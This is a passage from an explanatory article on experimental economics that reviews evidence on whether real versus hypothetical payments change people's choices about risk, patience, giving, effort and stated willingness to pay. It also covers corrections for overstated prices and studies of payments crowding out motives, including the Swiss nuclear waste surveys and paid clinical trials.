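points when the loss is 250. This is positive only while more than 26 cards remain, so a player should stop after six or seven cards. In half of the game's eight combinations of gains and losses, she should not turn over any. No more than 20% of the players in any group finished above zero. Kapadia and colleagues suspect that the paid players wanted to do better but didn't know how.

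The bonus may also have made some players more careful and others more reckless, with little change in the average. Players owed nothing if they finished below zero, so someone at minus 1,000 points had no money to lose by continuing to gamble. With about 50 people in each group, the experiment would probably have missed a small effect anyway.

### Waiting for money

To measure patience, researchers ask people to choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. When the payments are real, a participant who doubts that the researcher will send the money in seven months will take the smaller sum today, however patient she is. High inflation is another reason to take the money early. If she can borrow or save at a bank, she may simply compare the experimenter's interest rate with the bank's. Hypothetical payments avoid some of these problems, at least if participants accept that the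 later sum is certain to arrive.

Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues (2022), in *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same*, compared paying everyone, one person in ten, or nobody. Their 2,038 participants took part in a laboratory experiment in Spain, a field experiment in Nigeria or an online experiment in the UK. Using four measures of patience, they could rule out that paying one in ten or nobody changed the answers by more than 0.18 standard deviations compared with paying everyone.

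Brañas-Garza and colleagues (2020), in an earlier version with the same title, described the first two experiments in detail. Participants filled in one list of ten choices between today and one month from now, and another between one month and seven months from now. The Spanish students chose between €10 at the earlier date and €10 to €16 at the later one. From each person's answers, the researchers estimated the two parameters of a standard model of patience:

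value today = β × δ^t × x

Here x is the sum and t is the number of months until it arrives. δ (delta) is the discount factor for each month of waiting, and β (beta) is an extra discount factor for any sum that isn't immediate. The students averaged 0.827 for β and 0.937 for δ, so €10 in a month was worth about €7.75 to them today.

Among the 120 students, both those with real payments and those with imaginary ones waited for the larger sum in an average of 5.6 of the ten shorter-delay choices. For the longer delay, the averages were 2.7 with real payments and 2.8 with imaginary ones. The field experiment covered 721 households in northern Nigeria and again found no significant difference in the averages. This second result is weaker than the sample size suggests, because 65% of people took the earlier sum in every shorter-delay choice and 80% did so in every longer-delay choice. These people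 gave the least patient answers possible, so their answers could not show whether real money makes people less patient.

In the 2020 version, Brañas-Garza and colleagues concluded that paying one person in ten changed the answers and was a poor substitute for paying everyone. By the 2022 version they had the British data, and they concluded that paying one in ten worked about as well as paying everyone.

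Matousek, Havranek and Irsova (2021), in *Individual discount rates*, combined 927 estimates of impatience from 56 studies. After correcting for researchers' tendency to publish the results they expect, they put the average discount rate at 33% a year, which means that people want about $133 in a year in place of $100 now. People were less patient about health than about money, and more patient when the question was about losses. Estimates also depended on whether the experiment took place in a laboratory and whether the participants were students. Matousek and colleagues do not list real payment among the main influences. This agrees with the experiments but is only weak additional evidence, because studies with and without real payment also differ in many other ways.

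### Giving money away

In the dictator game, one person divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the division. Gneezy lists several experiments in which people gave away more when the money was hypothetical, as one would expect when giving costs them nothing. Gneezy also lists a 2008 experiment by Ben-Ner and colleagues that found no significant difference with $10 at stake.

Researchers have also varied the amount of money at stake. Engel's 2011 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments, covered stakes from $0 to $130, averaging about $22. Dictators kept a larger share when there was more to divide, but the effect was very small. Larney, Rotella and Barclay reached a similar conclusion in 2019.

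In the ultimatum game, the second person can reject the division, and then neither gets anything. People typically offer 40% to 50%, and the amount at stake hardly changes this. Hoffman and colleagues found no significant difference in the share offered between $10 and $100 games, and Larney and colleagues found no strong evidence across many studies that people offer a smaller share when the stakes are high. A person may offer half only because she fears rejection, so a steady share doesn't necessarily reflect steady generosity.

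The people who receive the offers do respond to the stakes. In an experiment in northeast India, Andersen and colleagues (2011) found that they rejected low offers much less often when more money was involved. Rejecting a fifth of $10 costs $2, while rejecting a fifth of $1,000 costs $200. Gneezy compares this to the law of demand, with people buying less fairness as its price rises. They may value fairness just as much at both prices, but a researcher who used only small sums would overestimate how often people reject unfair offers when the sums are large.

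### Care and effort

Payment could make people answer more carefully without changing the average answer, which would raise choice precision. In 1999 Camerer and Hogarth reviewed 74 studies that compared no, low and high performance pay. The most common result was no effect on average performance, although answers often clustered more closely around the best one. They also found no replicated study in which higher pay alone made people fully rational. In 1979 Grether and Plott tested whether real money would reduce preference reversals, in which people choose one lottery but put a higher price on the other. They expected a reduction but did not find one.

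Hackethal and colleagues checked in several ways whether real stakes made people more careful and found almost no sign that they did. People with real stakes gave answers that varied as much as those of people with hypothetical stakes, and they were as likely to drop out. They were also as likely to switch back and forth in the Holt and Laury list, which 15% of all participants did. They spent longer on the experiment as a whole, but only because they had to read about the payments. Brañas-Garza and colleagues found that answers about the longer delay varied significantly more with imaginary money in Nigeria, but not among the Spanish students.

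Time spent thinking is a poor guide to the quality of an answer in any case, as the Nairobi experiment by Enke and colleagues showed with its very high stakes. Very large rewards can even do harm. Ariely and colleagues (2009) found that people offered very high pay did worse on some tasks that required memory, creativity or motor skill. (Very small payments can backfire too, for different reasons.)

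Real money has a much clearer effect when the task is work. In *Real incentives really matter*, Drobner, Goerg and Kopsacheilis (2026) gave people a task that required real effort and varied both their fixed pay and their pay per unit of work. People worked a little harder for hypothetical per-unit pay than when none was mentioned. They worked much harder for real per-unit pay, and even hugely inflated hypothetical rates did not close the gap. Higher fixed pay also increased effort and made people respond more to the hypothetical rates, but real per-unit pay was far more cost-effective.

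This does not contradict the studies of risk and patience. Work is tiring, and hypothetical pay does not compensate for it. Saying that one prefers €13 in a month to €10 today takes no more effort than saying the opposite, so someone who knows her preference has little reason to misstate it. The difference matters when a preference experiment is also hard work. After two hours of comparing complicated products, a participant may start ticking whichever option is closest, and the null results from short online tasks don't show that hypothetical pay would keep her attention.

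### Should every experiment pay?

Many economists treat payment as compulsory. The journal *Experimental Economics* considers only experiments with incentives, and Davis and Holt called the failure to use them a "fatal error" in a 1993 textbook. Gneezy points out that they offered no evidence for this. He would keep payment standard for the main behavior in a study, but thinks researchers should be free to measure secondary things, such as attitudes to risk, without it.

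Gneezy argues partly from money: a strict rule requiring payment shuts out young researchers with small budgets, and the cost limits the size and variety of samples. He also argues that payment makes experiments complicated. For example, Charness and colleagues (2018) found no significant difference between men and women on a full price list of ten choices about risk, but when each person made just one of those choices, women were clearly more cautious. A researcher can pay for a single choice too, so this is an argument against long lists. Gneezy's better example is a German study by Dohmen and colleagues (2011), in which a general unpaid question about risk predicted some of the risks people took in life.

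Some evidence supports paying participants. Eckel, Wilson and Yang (2025) found that people's tolerance for risk was more stable over time when measured with paid lotteries than with surveys. Defenders of payment can also point out that, by the figures Gneezy cites, 61% of economics experiments replicate, compared with 36% in psychology. Gneezy credits economists' stricter procedures in general, and the figures don't show how much payment contributes.

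Gneezy argues that payment is more likely to change the size of an effect than its direction. If so, researchers could use imaginary money to test whether fairness makes people more generous, but would need real money to measure how much they give. Holt and Laury's results are a problem for this view. Whether people become more cautious as stakes rise is a question about direction, and choices with imaginary money wrongly showed no change. Fitzgerald's point that a correct average does not guarantee a correct treatment effect also applies here.

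But the same results also count against paying only a few dollars, which is the usual way of following the norm. People choosing between real prizes of $2 and $3.85 made about as many safe choices as people imagining prizes of hundreds, so neither group showed what people do when hundreds of real dollars are at stake. Large imaginary stakes may sometimes predict those choices better than small real ones. Gneezy and colleagues (2025) found this for the Allais paradox, in which people give certainty more weight than expected utility theory allows. They also found that the paradox became stronger as the stakes rose.

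## Overstated willingness to pay and its corrections

Small real payments rarely change how people choose between lotteries, or between earlier and later sums, but they change the prices people name. People usually say they would pay more for something when they know they won't have to. For *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical*, Brzozowicz and Krawczyk (2022) asked nearly 800 customers at a Warsaw shopping center for the highest price they would pay for a hand-painted mug. The average was about 42 zlotys (€9) when the sale was imaginary and 16 when it was real.

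The difference from lottery experiments probably arises because a buyer gives up her own money, whereas a participant choosing between two lotteries receives a gift either way. When the sale is imaginary, the buyer no longer has her main reason for naming a low price.

### How large is the gap?

Researchers usually express hypothetical bias in prices as the average imaginary price divided by the average real one. If people name $8 for an imaginary mug and $6 for a real one, the ratio is 1.33. An early and much-quoted meta-analysis by List and Gallet (2001) put the average ratio at about 3. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, applied stricter rules, leaving out studies that asked the imaginary and the real question in different formats. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer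 goods*, covered only private goods, which people buy for themselves. Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2020), in *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias*, also included public goods, such as a cleaner river, which everyone can enjoy whether or not they pay. The table also includes a 2017 meta-analysis by Foster and Burrows.

| Meta-analysis | Studies | Ratios | Typical ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet | 29 | 58 | mean about 3 |
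| Murphy and colleagues | 28 | 83 | mean 2.60, median 1.35 |
| Foster and Burrows | 78 | 432 | median 1.39 |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 77 | 115 | mean of logarithms, 1.21 |
| Atozou and colleagues | 87 | 462 | mean 2.11, median 1.41 |

The means are much higher than the medians because a few studies found very high ratios. The ratios in Murphy and colleagues range from 0.76 to 25.08. The ten highest average 10.3, and the other 73 average 1.54. Comparing a mean from one paper with a median from another therefore makes the field look more divided than it is. Fitzgerald, for example, reports that overstatement in meta-analyses ranges from 35% to 200%, but the 35% is Murphy and colleagues' median and the 200% matches List and Gallet's mean. Murphy and colleagues' mean is 160%.

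Schmidt and Bijmolt's figure is low partly because they averaged the logarithms of the ratios, which gives extreme values less influence. (The ordinary average of 1 and 9 is 5, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 3.) They also dropped two results in which people were off by a factor of eight or nine.

The median ratios of about 1.4 look like the best guide to how much people overstate their willingness to pay in an ordinary study. But the later meta-analyses reuse many of the earlier ones' studies, so their agreement is not independent evidence. Many of the ratios also come from surveys that already used methods meant to reduce the bias. Excluding those surveys raises Atozou and colleagues' median from 1.41 to 1.58.

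The bias may also grow with the price. Murphy and colleagues fitted the formula

ln(real price) = 0.199 + 0.498 ln(stated price) + 0.046 [ln(stated price)]²

where ln is the natural logarithm. It predicts a real price of $3.89 when people state $7.18, a ratio of 1.84, and $10.24 when they state $26.55, a ratio of 2.59. (The paper also says that the ratio is essentially 1 at a stated price of $10, but this formula gives about 2.) Some of the pattern is unavoidable, because a study in which people happened to overstate a lot will have both a high stated price and a high ratio. Schmidt and Bijmolt related the ratio to the real price instead and found that it rose by only about 2% for every $100. Their method errs the other way, since an unusually low real price makes the ratio high, so the true effect of price probably lies somewhere in between.

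### Public goods and question formats

The evidence is inconsistent on whether overstatement is larger for public goods than for private ones, though many economists expect it to be. List and Gallet found more overstatement for public goods, and so did *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018), a meta-analysis of 131 studies. Foster and Burrows found more for private goods. Murphy and colleagues got different answers depending on which other variables they included in the regression. Atozou and colleagues found no significant difference, with medians of 1.39 for public goods and 1.41 for private ones.

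Actual payments are also a less reliable measure of value for public goods. If a researcher collects donations for a cleaner river, some people who value it will give nothing and hope that others pay. Donations then understate what the river is worth to them, and the ratio of stated to actual payments comes out too high even if their survey answers were honest.

Studies disagree more sharply about whether choice experiments overstate willingness to pay less than direct questions do. In these experiments, people choose repeatedly among products that differ in several features, including price, and the researcher infers willingness to pay from their choices. Marketing researchers often recommend this method, which resembles shopping and draws less attention to price than a direct question does. Schmidt and Bijmolt found more bias with indirect methods, mostly choice experiments, than with direct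 questions. For everyday goods, their model predicts that direct questions overstate real willingness to pay by 9% and indirect methods by 19%. For specialty goods, which people search hard for before buying, the figures are 28% and 40%. Murphy and colleagues, however, found less bias with choices, as did Penn and Hu.

Part of this conflict comes from how the two analyses classify questions. "Would you buy this for $20?" counts as a choice in Murphy and colleagues' analysis but as a direct question in Schmidt and Bijmolt's. The two results are compatible if simple yes-or-no questions produce less overstatement than long series of product comparisons. Schmidt and Bijmolt suggest that in a long series people may make their first choice almost at random and then stay consistent with it, or notice which product is cheaper without considering how much it costs.

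None of these comparisons is an experiment, because the studies differ in many ways at once. The results for students even conflict, with a larger bias in Murphy and colleagues' meta-analysis and a smaller one in Schmidt and Bijmolt's.

### Why people overstate

No single theory of hypothetical bias is generally accepted. One possible explanation is that people forget their budgets, since someone who imagines buying a $300 camera doesn't have to think about rent. In an experiment with a voucher for a portrait, Brzozowicz and Krawczyk found that people naming an imaginary price were less likely to say they had considered whether they needed it, and had paid relatively more attention to the artist and her technique. But if budgets were the main cause, the bias should be much worse for expensive goods, and the increase Schmidt and Bijmolt found, 2% per $100, is small.

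Saying yes to paying for a cleaner river also requires no actual payment and makes the respondent look good, both to the interviewer and to herself. With yes-or-no questions, someone who would pay $10 but is asked about $30 may be tempted to say yes because she worries that "no" will sound as if she doesn't care about the river at all. This should make yes-or-no questions especially unreliable, which is hard to reconcile with Murphy and colleagues' finding that choices reduce the bias. But they had to leave out 13 studies that reported only the percentage of people who said yes, so their data may miss some of the problem.

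Misunderstood payment rules could also contribute to the bias by leading buyers to bid too little when the sale is real. If this were common, practice auctions should raise real bids and shrink the bias. But Schmidt and Bijmolt found that the predicted bias for direct questions was larger in studies with practice rounds (33%) than in studies that only explained the rule (9%).

Finally, respondents may misstate what they would pay to influence a decision, which could push answers up or down. A customer who suspects that a shop will use her answer to set its prices has reason to name a low figure, while one who wants the shop to stock the product has reason to sound enthusiastic.

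### When a survey can change what happens

In 2007 the economists Richard Carson and Theodore Groves argued that the word "hypothetical" covers two different kinds of survey. If respondents believe that their answers will change nothing, every answer has the same consequences for them, and economic theory can't predict what they will say. If they think a government may act on the results, and they care what it does, the survey is consequential, and they have a reason to give whichever answer helps bring about the result they want. Little (2012) notes that, on this view, it is a mistake to sort all data into hypothetical and actual.

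Suppose a cleaner river is worth $20 to a woman, and an interviewer asks whether she would donate $50 toward a cleanup. She believes that saying yes raises the chance of the cleanup by one percentage point and that she won't have to pay. Saying yes is worth 0.01 × $20, or 20 cents, to her and costs nothing, so she should say yes whether the amount is $50 or $5,000. When a charity later asks for the money, she can refuse and hope that others give. A researcher who compared her two answers would find a large hypothetical bias, even though she acted in her own interest both times.

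Now suppose the cleanup would come with a compulsory tax. If v is the river's value to her, t is the tax, and a yes raises the chance of the cleanup by d, her expected gain from saying yes is

d × (v − t)

With a $50 tax, she loses 0.01 × $30, or 30 cents, by saying yes. With a $15 tax, she gains 5 cents. Saying yes benefits her exactly when the river is worth more to her than the tax, so she does best by answering honestly, however small d is.

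The question format also affects whether people answer truthfully. If officials fix the tax at $15 and average the values that people name, a respondent who values the good at more than that should say $1,000 to raise the average. Most private goods can't be paid for through a compulsory charge. If a shop asks whether she would buy a new mug for $10, she has a reason to say yes, because she can decide later not to buy it. Making a survey about a private good consequential may therefore increase exaggeration.

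Lewis, Richardson and Schuhmann (2025) explain that economists consider a single yes-or-no question incentive compatible when payment is compulsory and the survey is consequential. They add that such a question yields little information, so estimates of willingness to pay can be imprecise and unreliable.

The incentive to answer truthfully is also weak. In the example, a false yes to the $50 tax costs the woman 30 cents on average, and that assumes her answer shifts the odds by a full percentage point. In a survey of thousands, the cost would be a small fraction of a cent. A respondent who enjoys sounding generous could easily decide the pleasure is worth that much. So people may still lie even though, as Carson and Groves show, a well-designed survey doesn't reward them for it.

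Atozou and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. In one of their regressions, question formats that would be incentive compatible with real stakes were associated with a ratio about a quarter lower for public goods, but the estimates imply a ratio about a fifth higher for private goods. They suspect that imaginary auctions confuse people. People also have no reason to bid honestly in an auction where nobody buys anything.

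### Price anchors

Scaling down all hypothetical prices by the same proportion may not correct them, because they may not all be overstated equally. Brzozowicz and Krawczyk's experiments on anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls people's answers toward it, show why. In the classic demonstration of anchoring, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then guessed what share of the United Nations' members were African countries. People who saw a higher number tended to guess a higher share.

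The experimenters divided the customers in the mug experiment into four groups. They first asked each customer whether she would pay a given price for the mug, either 10 or 60 zlotys depending on her group. This price was the anchor. They then asked for the highest price she would pay. The sale was imaginary for half of the customers and real for the other half, who bought under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak rule, in which a random draw sets the price. A second experiment in the same shopping center used jars of flavored honey. For the portrait voucher, offered to students, the anchors were 20 and 80 zlotys. The table shows the average highest price people said they would pay, in zlotys.

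| Product | Imaginary, low anchor | Imaginary, high anchor | Real, low anchor | Real, high anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait voucher | 82.08 | 98.10 | 30.04 | 29.03 |
| Mug | 33.97 | 49.39 | 15.48 | 16.19 |
| Honey | 28.00 | 41.41 | 15.76 | 17.96 |

The high anchor raised the amount people would pay for the mug by 15 zlotys (45%) in imaginary sales and by less than 1 zloty (5%) in real ones. Imaginary sales therefore exaggerated the effect of suggesting a higher price, which is the distortion of treatment effects that Fitzgerald warned about. No single correction would fix this, because imaginary prices were 2.2 times real ones with the low anchor and 3.1 times with the high one.

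The paper's title overstates the case a little. For honey, the anchor raised real prices by 14%, which was significant in the simplest statistical test. For the voucher, the anchor's effect on real prices did not differ significantly from its effect on imaginary ones. Brzozowicz and Krawczyk had also run two earlier experiments with mascara, but left them out because the anchor did not affect even imaginary prices, so there was no effect for real stakes to reduce. The mug and honey results are strong, but they come from products chosen partly because shoppers would not know the usual price.

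Real stakes may weaken anchors because moving away from a suggested number takes effort, and people make that effort only when money depends on their answer. Payment has not reduced anchoring in factual guesses, perhaps because people already want to get those right. Brzozowicz and Krawczyk also sketch an alternative explanation, that some people are ashamed of how little they would pay but admit it when an inflated answer would cost them money or when a low anchor suggests that a low price is acceptable.

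If that is right, mentioning a low price could be an easy way to correct hypothetical answers. But in these experiments, people who saw the low anchor still named hypothetical prices 1.8 to 2.7 times as high as the real ones. The experiments also had no group without an anchor, so we can't tell whether the low one reduced the bias at all.

### Warnings and oaths

The crudest correction is to divide every answer by a fixed number. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration once proposed dividing by two. This would make the estimate about a third too low for a study with Murphy and colleagues' median ratio of 1.35, and more than 12 times too high for their most extreme study. Most researchers therefore try to change how people answer, or to screen out doubtful answers.

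The most popular correction is the cheap-talk script, which Cummings and Taylor introduced in 1999. Before the valuation questions, respondents read that people in surveys tend to say they would pay more than they really would. The original script also discusses why this happens and asks respondents to answer as if they had to pay. Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga (2025), in *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments*, examined the scripts in 172 articles and found that only about 10% contained all three parts of the original. Most had between 51 and 200 words. "Cheap talk" therefore covers several different treatments, which may be one reason its results vary.

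Xhakollari and colleagues examined 12 articles that tested whether the warning worked. Three found that it did, and four had mixed results. Even the successes are less convincing than they sound. In a study of chicken and beef by Carlsson and colleagues, the half of respondents who read the warning were willing to pay less for every feature of the chicken and some features of the beef. But nobody in either group bought any meat, so the experiment couldn't show whether the lower answers were more accurate. Moser and colleagues did include a group that made real purchases in their study of apples. The warning significantly lowered willingness to pay for only one feature, and it didn't remove the bias.

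A warning seems to work best on people who don't know the product well. Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, found that a warning works better when the bias is larger, when the good is a public one, and when respondents are also reminded of their budgets.

Respondents who take an oath promise to answer honestly, sometimes by signing a statement, before they see any prices. This should help when people knowingly inflate their answers to please an interviewer. It is less likely to help a woman who sincerely believes she would spend $50 on the river because she hasn't thought about her other bills. Meta-analyses can't yet show how well oaths work. Only four of the ratios that Atozou and colleagues collected came from surveys that used honesty techniques.

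### Unsure answers and consequential surveys

In certainty adjustment, the researcher asks a respondent who has said yes to a price how sure she is, often on a scale from 1 to 10, and counts a yes below some cutoff as a no. Suppose 60 out of 100 people say they would give $20 for a cleaner river, and 35 of them rate their certainty at 8 or higher. With a cutoff of 8, the estimated share of donors falls from 60% to 35%.

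Loomis (2014) concluded in a review that this method can bring stated values down to the level of actual cash contributions. However, researchers have to choose the right cutoff. A researcher who knows that 35% of people really donate can see that the cutoff should be 8. But researchers mostly use surveys when they can't observe real payments, and then they can't tell whether to use 7, 8 or 10. The method also only changes yeses to noes, so it lowers the estimate even when there was no bias to correct.

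Corrections may lower imaginary prices too much. Estimates by Atozou and colleagues imply that cheap talk lowers the ratio of imaginary to real prices by about 25% and certainty adjustment by about 47%. Cheap talk would therefore reduce their median uncorrected ratio of 1.58 to 1.19, while certainty adjustment would reduce it to 0.83, putting imaginary prices below real ones. This calculation is rough, because researchers may have tested the corrections mainly where the bias was severe. In the nine studies in Murphy and colleagues that reported results with and without a correction, the median ratio was 2.66 without it and 1.18 with it. An ordinary survey starts with a much smaller bias, so correcting it would help less.

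To make a survey consequential, researchers tell respondents that officials will see the results and may act on them. Many also ask afterwards whether respondents believed this, and some analyze the believers separately. According to Quality Assurance Magazine's *Consumer spending surveys may not tell real story*, Penn and Hu's 2018 meta-analysis found that consequentiality reduced the gap between hypothetical and real spending by 95%. But the article describes the method as emphasizing the value of honest answers, which is closer to an oath than to Carson and Groves's idea of consequentiality. Studies of consequentiality are also scarce, providing 17 of the more than 460 ratios in Atozou and colleagues.

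Researchers can choose who reads a statement that the survey will have consequences, but not who believes it. People who want a cleaner river may be more likely to believe that the government will listen, so comparing believers with doubters mixes the effect of the belief with differences in what the two groups want. The statement also has to be true, which rules it out for most academic surveys because no official plans to use the results.

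## Rewards that change how people see the choice

People draw conclusions from an offer of money, although economists usually treat a payment as money added to one side of a choice. A large payment for joining a drug trial may suggest that the drug is dangerous, and a few dollars for helping a stranger can make a kindness feel like badly paid work. A generous offer may also lead people to look for reasons to accept. The payment then changes their answers by more or less than the money alone would, and a researcher who overlooks this will misjudge how much people like the option.

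### When a higher payment lowers acceptance

The value of accepting an offer, in dollars, is

u + m + s(m)

A person accepts an option if u + m + s(m) is above zero, where u is what accepting is worth to her when nobody pays her, m is the payment, and s(m) is the change the payment causes in how she sees the option. Standard economic models set s(m) to zero for every payment. *Economic incentives and social preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2011) calls this assumption separability and surveys 50 experiments that could test it.

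Introducing a payment makes a person less willing if s(m) is negative and outweighs m. Raising a payment makes her less willing if each extra dollar lowers s(m) by more than a dollar. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes separate the effect of a payment's presence from the effect of its size, and a simple version of their model is

s(m) = −c − km, for any payment above zero

where c is what the option loses as soon as money comes into it, and k is what it loses with each dollar. Suppose a man would help a stranger load a sofa into a van because the good deed is worth $10 to him, and let c be $15 and k be 0.2. He helps for nothing. For $5 the total is 10 + 5 − 15 − 1, or −$1, so he refuses. For $30 it is 10 + 30 − 15 − 6, or $19, and he is keener than when the help was free. Any payment below c/(1 − k), here $18.75, leaves him less willing than no payment at all. If k were above 1, every raise would put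 him off further.

Heyman and Ariely (2004) found roughly this pattern when they asked people how willing they would be to help with a sofa. A small payment made them much less willing than no payment, and a moderate payment made them more willing. From these answers, Bowles and Polanía-Reyes estimate that the mere presence of money cut willingness by 27%.

The $30 offer also shows why this crowding out of a motive is easy to miss. The man became more willing even though his view of the favor worsened by $21. To detect the loss, a researcher has to know what the money would have done by itself. Irlenbusch and Ruchala (2008) could calculate this because purely selfish players in their game would put 25 units into a common fund. The 192 German students who played put in 37 on average. With a large bonus for the top contributor, selfish players would have put in 50, and the students put in 53.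 The bonus raised contributions, but the amount students gave beyond the selfish level fell from 12 units to 3.

Incentives can also make people less selfish, which economists call crowding in. Cardenas (2004) had Colombian villagers play a game about a shared natural resource, and they took 44% less than selfish players would have. When they faced a small fine for taking too much, they took 55% less than selfish players facing the same fine would have. Raising the fine changed almost nothing, so the fine seems to have worked by reminding villagers that the resource belonged to everyone.

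### The Swiss nuclear waste surveys

The most famous example of crowding out comes from a survey. In 1997 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee reported asking Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste site in their community, with and without compensation. According to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), acceptance among 305 residents fell from 50.8% without compensation to 24.6% with it. In another survey of 206 residents, it fell from 41.0% to 27.4%. The amount of compensation offered did not affect acceptance.

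If s(m) were zero, acceptance could not have fallen. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee argue that residents had been willing to host the site as a civic duty, and that the offer of money made hosting it seem like a trade instead. Other explanations also fit the acceptance rates. Residents may have taken the offer as a sign that the site was dangerous, or turned it down hoping for a better one.

The stakes were also hypothetical, which probably matters a good deal. If a resident who switched from yes to no counted the money in full, the offer must have worsened her view of the site by more than the compensation and her initial willingness combined. But she may have given imaginary money little weight, while the thought of taking a bribe is unpleasant even in a survey. That would also explain why larger offers did no better.

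Local voters did support a repository project when real money was at stake, according to NEI Magazine. The canton of Nidwalden rejected a test tunnel for a proposed repository at Wellenberg, with 57.5% against, but voters in the host community, which would have gained financially, were in favor. There was no vote without payment to compare this with, so the money may still have crowded out some support, but evidently not enough to turn the host community against the project.

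The Swiss don't seem to object to compensation in principle either. The Swiss Times' *68 percent of those affected accept deep geological repository in Stadel ZH* (2024) reports that in a survey of 1,006 people for the national waste agency, 66% said they would accept a repository where they live. gfs.bern's *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance* adds that 71% agreed with a reward for the host region, as long as it was not excessive. But approving of a reward for a host region is different from accepting one for one's own region, and the survey did not test whether offering a reward changes anyone's answer.

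### Small payments for quiz answers and donations

Writers on crowding out often cite *Pay Enough* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 1998), which appeared in a journal in 2000. Gneezy and Rustichini gave 160 students in Haifa a fixed fee and a 50-question quiz. Some students received nothing more, and others received 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels per correct answer. In a second experiment, pairs of high-school students collected for charity door to door. The researchers promised some pairs a reward worth 1% or 10% of what they collected and the others nothing.

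| Quiz: pay per correct answer | Average correct | Charity: reward, as a share of the amount collected | Average collected (shekels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | None | 238.67 |
| 0.1 shekel | 23.1 | 1% | 153.67 |
| 1 shekel | 34.7 | 10% | 219.33 |
| 3 shekels | 34.1 | | |

In both experiments people did worse for a tiny payment than for none. But the experiments measured performance, not preferences. The evidence is also weaker than the study's fame suggests, since both drops were significant only at the 10% level. Much of the drop in quiz scores came from students who barely tried. Of the 40 students on the smallest payment, 11 got fewer than 16 answers right, compared with 6 of the 40 who had no payment per answer. Without these low scorers, the averages were 30.7 and 33.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

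Gneezy and Rustichini think that any mention of pay makes people see the task as a job and then judge whether it pays enough. Few people expect this. When 53 other students could give a quiz-taker 0.1 shekel per correct answer out of their own earnings, 46 did. Experimenters may make the same mistake. Gneezy points out that the usual theory of experimental payments largely ignores how a payment interacts with the motives people already have.

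### High pay as a warning

In *Picking and Choosing Among Phase I Trials*, a study of people who take part in early drug tests, one paid volunteer told interviewers, "The more they pay you, presumably the riskier it is." Another volunteer reasoned the same way about a trial that paid $4,000 and listed strokes and cancer among its possible side effects, but she had enrolled anyway. For her, s(m) was presumably negative but smaller in magnitude than the payment.

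It can be reasonable to infer from high pay that a clinical trial is risky. Trials are supposed to pay for time and inconvenience, not risk, but *When money talks* (Leuker, Samartzidis and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey in which about a third of research institutes said they consider risk when setting pay. Leuker and colleagues asked 1,428 people in Britain to judge an imaginary trial of an Ebola vaccine that paid £50, £1,000 or £10,000. On average, the payment had no clear effect on how many side effects people expected.

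The exception was the 27% who considered £10,000 less ethical than £1,000. The estimates imply that they expected about 18 volunteers in 100 to have side effects at £1,000 and 24 at £10,000, while those who preferred the higher payment expected about 23 and 22. So the first group became more worried as the pay rose, but ended up only slightly more worried than everyone else. Leuker and colleagues grouped respondents by their answer to a question at the end of the survey, after they had seen all three payments, and someone who had just imagined many side effects at £10,000 might well call that payment unethical. The respondents were also judging the trial for others, not deciding whether to join.

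In *Informative inducement*, Cryder, London and colleagues (2010) measured people's own interest in risky studies and how risky they thought the studies were. People took large payments to mean more risk and spent more time learning about studies that seemed risky, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Human guinea pigs link pay and risk levels*. Higher pay was also associated with higher perceived risk in *Attitudes Toward Payment for Research Participation*, a US survey of 292 people living with HIV.

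In real trials, the warning does not seem to outweigh the appeal of the money, at least for modest sums. In a study described by MDedge, Scott Halpern and colleagues offered nearly 1,300 people up to $500 to join one of two low-risk trials. Larger payments raised enrollment in one trial and made no difference in the other, and they did not appear to make people accept more risk.

Someone who infers danger from the pay sees a £10,000 trial as riskier than a £1,000 one. Comparing her answers about the two trials therefore does not show researchers how much she values the extra £9,000, whether the higher pay makes her more or less willing to take part overall.

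### Paying people to eat insects

One remedy is to tell people that chance set the payment. In *An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making*, Ambuehl (2024) offered 671 American students either $3 or $30 to eat whole insects, such as mealworms and mole crickets. The students all knew both amounts and knew that chance decided which one they were offered, so nobody could take $30 as a hint that the insects were especially nasty.

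Before deciding, 400 of the students chose to watch one of two six-minute videos, one giving reasons to eat insects and the other giving reasons not to. The video in favor was chosen by 81.2% of those offered $3 and 88.7% of those offered $30. Ethics committees worry about this kind of effect, which they call undue inducement, because the money leads people to ignore the risks and accept something they would otherwise refuse.

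The videos may have affected decisions. Among students who could choose one, the larger payment raised acceptance from 38% to 71%. Among those who saw no video, acceptance rose from 36% to 59%. The 10-percentage-point difference between these increases was not statistically significant.

Ambuehl then tested whether people had chosen badly by having them look at, touch and smell the insects and name the lowest payment they would now accept. A student who had agreed to $30 and now wanted $45 had made a $15 mistake. About a fifth of choices at $3 were mistakes, and just under a tenth at $30. The lower rate at $30 offers limited reassurance, because $30 compensates for much more disgust than $3, and the original offer may have influenced the later prices. When Ambuehl instead used prices from students who had been offered $3 and seen no video, the higher payment increased losses as well as gains.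 Even then, he found no case for allowing the deal at $3 but banning it at $30, however much weight he gave to the losses.

Choosing the encouraging video can be sensible. A person who can't learn everything about an offer may accept one she will regret or refuse one she would have been glad to accept. A higher payment means she loses more by wrongly refusing, so she should look harder for reasons to accept.

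Ambuehl's second experiment allows a calculation. Participants could take a payment of m euros in return for a 50% risk of losing €100, and they first picked one of two computerized advisors. The Bold Advisor always recommended accepting when no loss was coming, and did so half the time when one was. The Cautious Advisor always recommended refusing when a loss was coming, and did so half the time when none was. If a participant follows the advice and keeps the payment even when she loses the €100, her expected gain is

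Bold Advisor: 0.5m + 0.25(m − 100) = 0.75m − 25

Cautious Advisor: 0.25m

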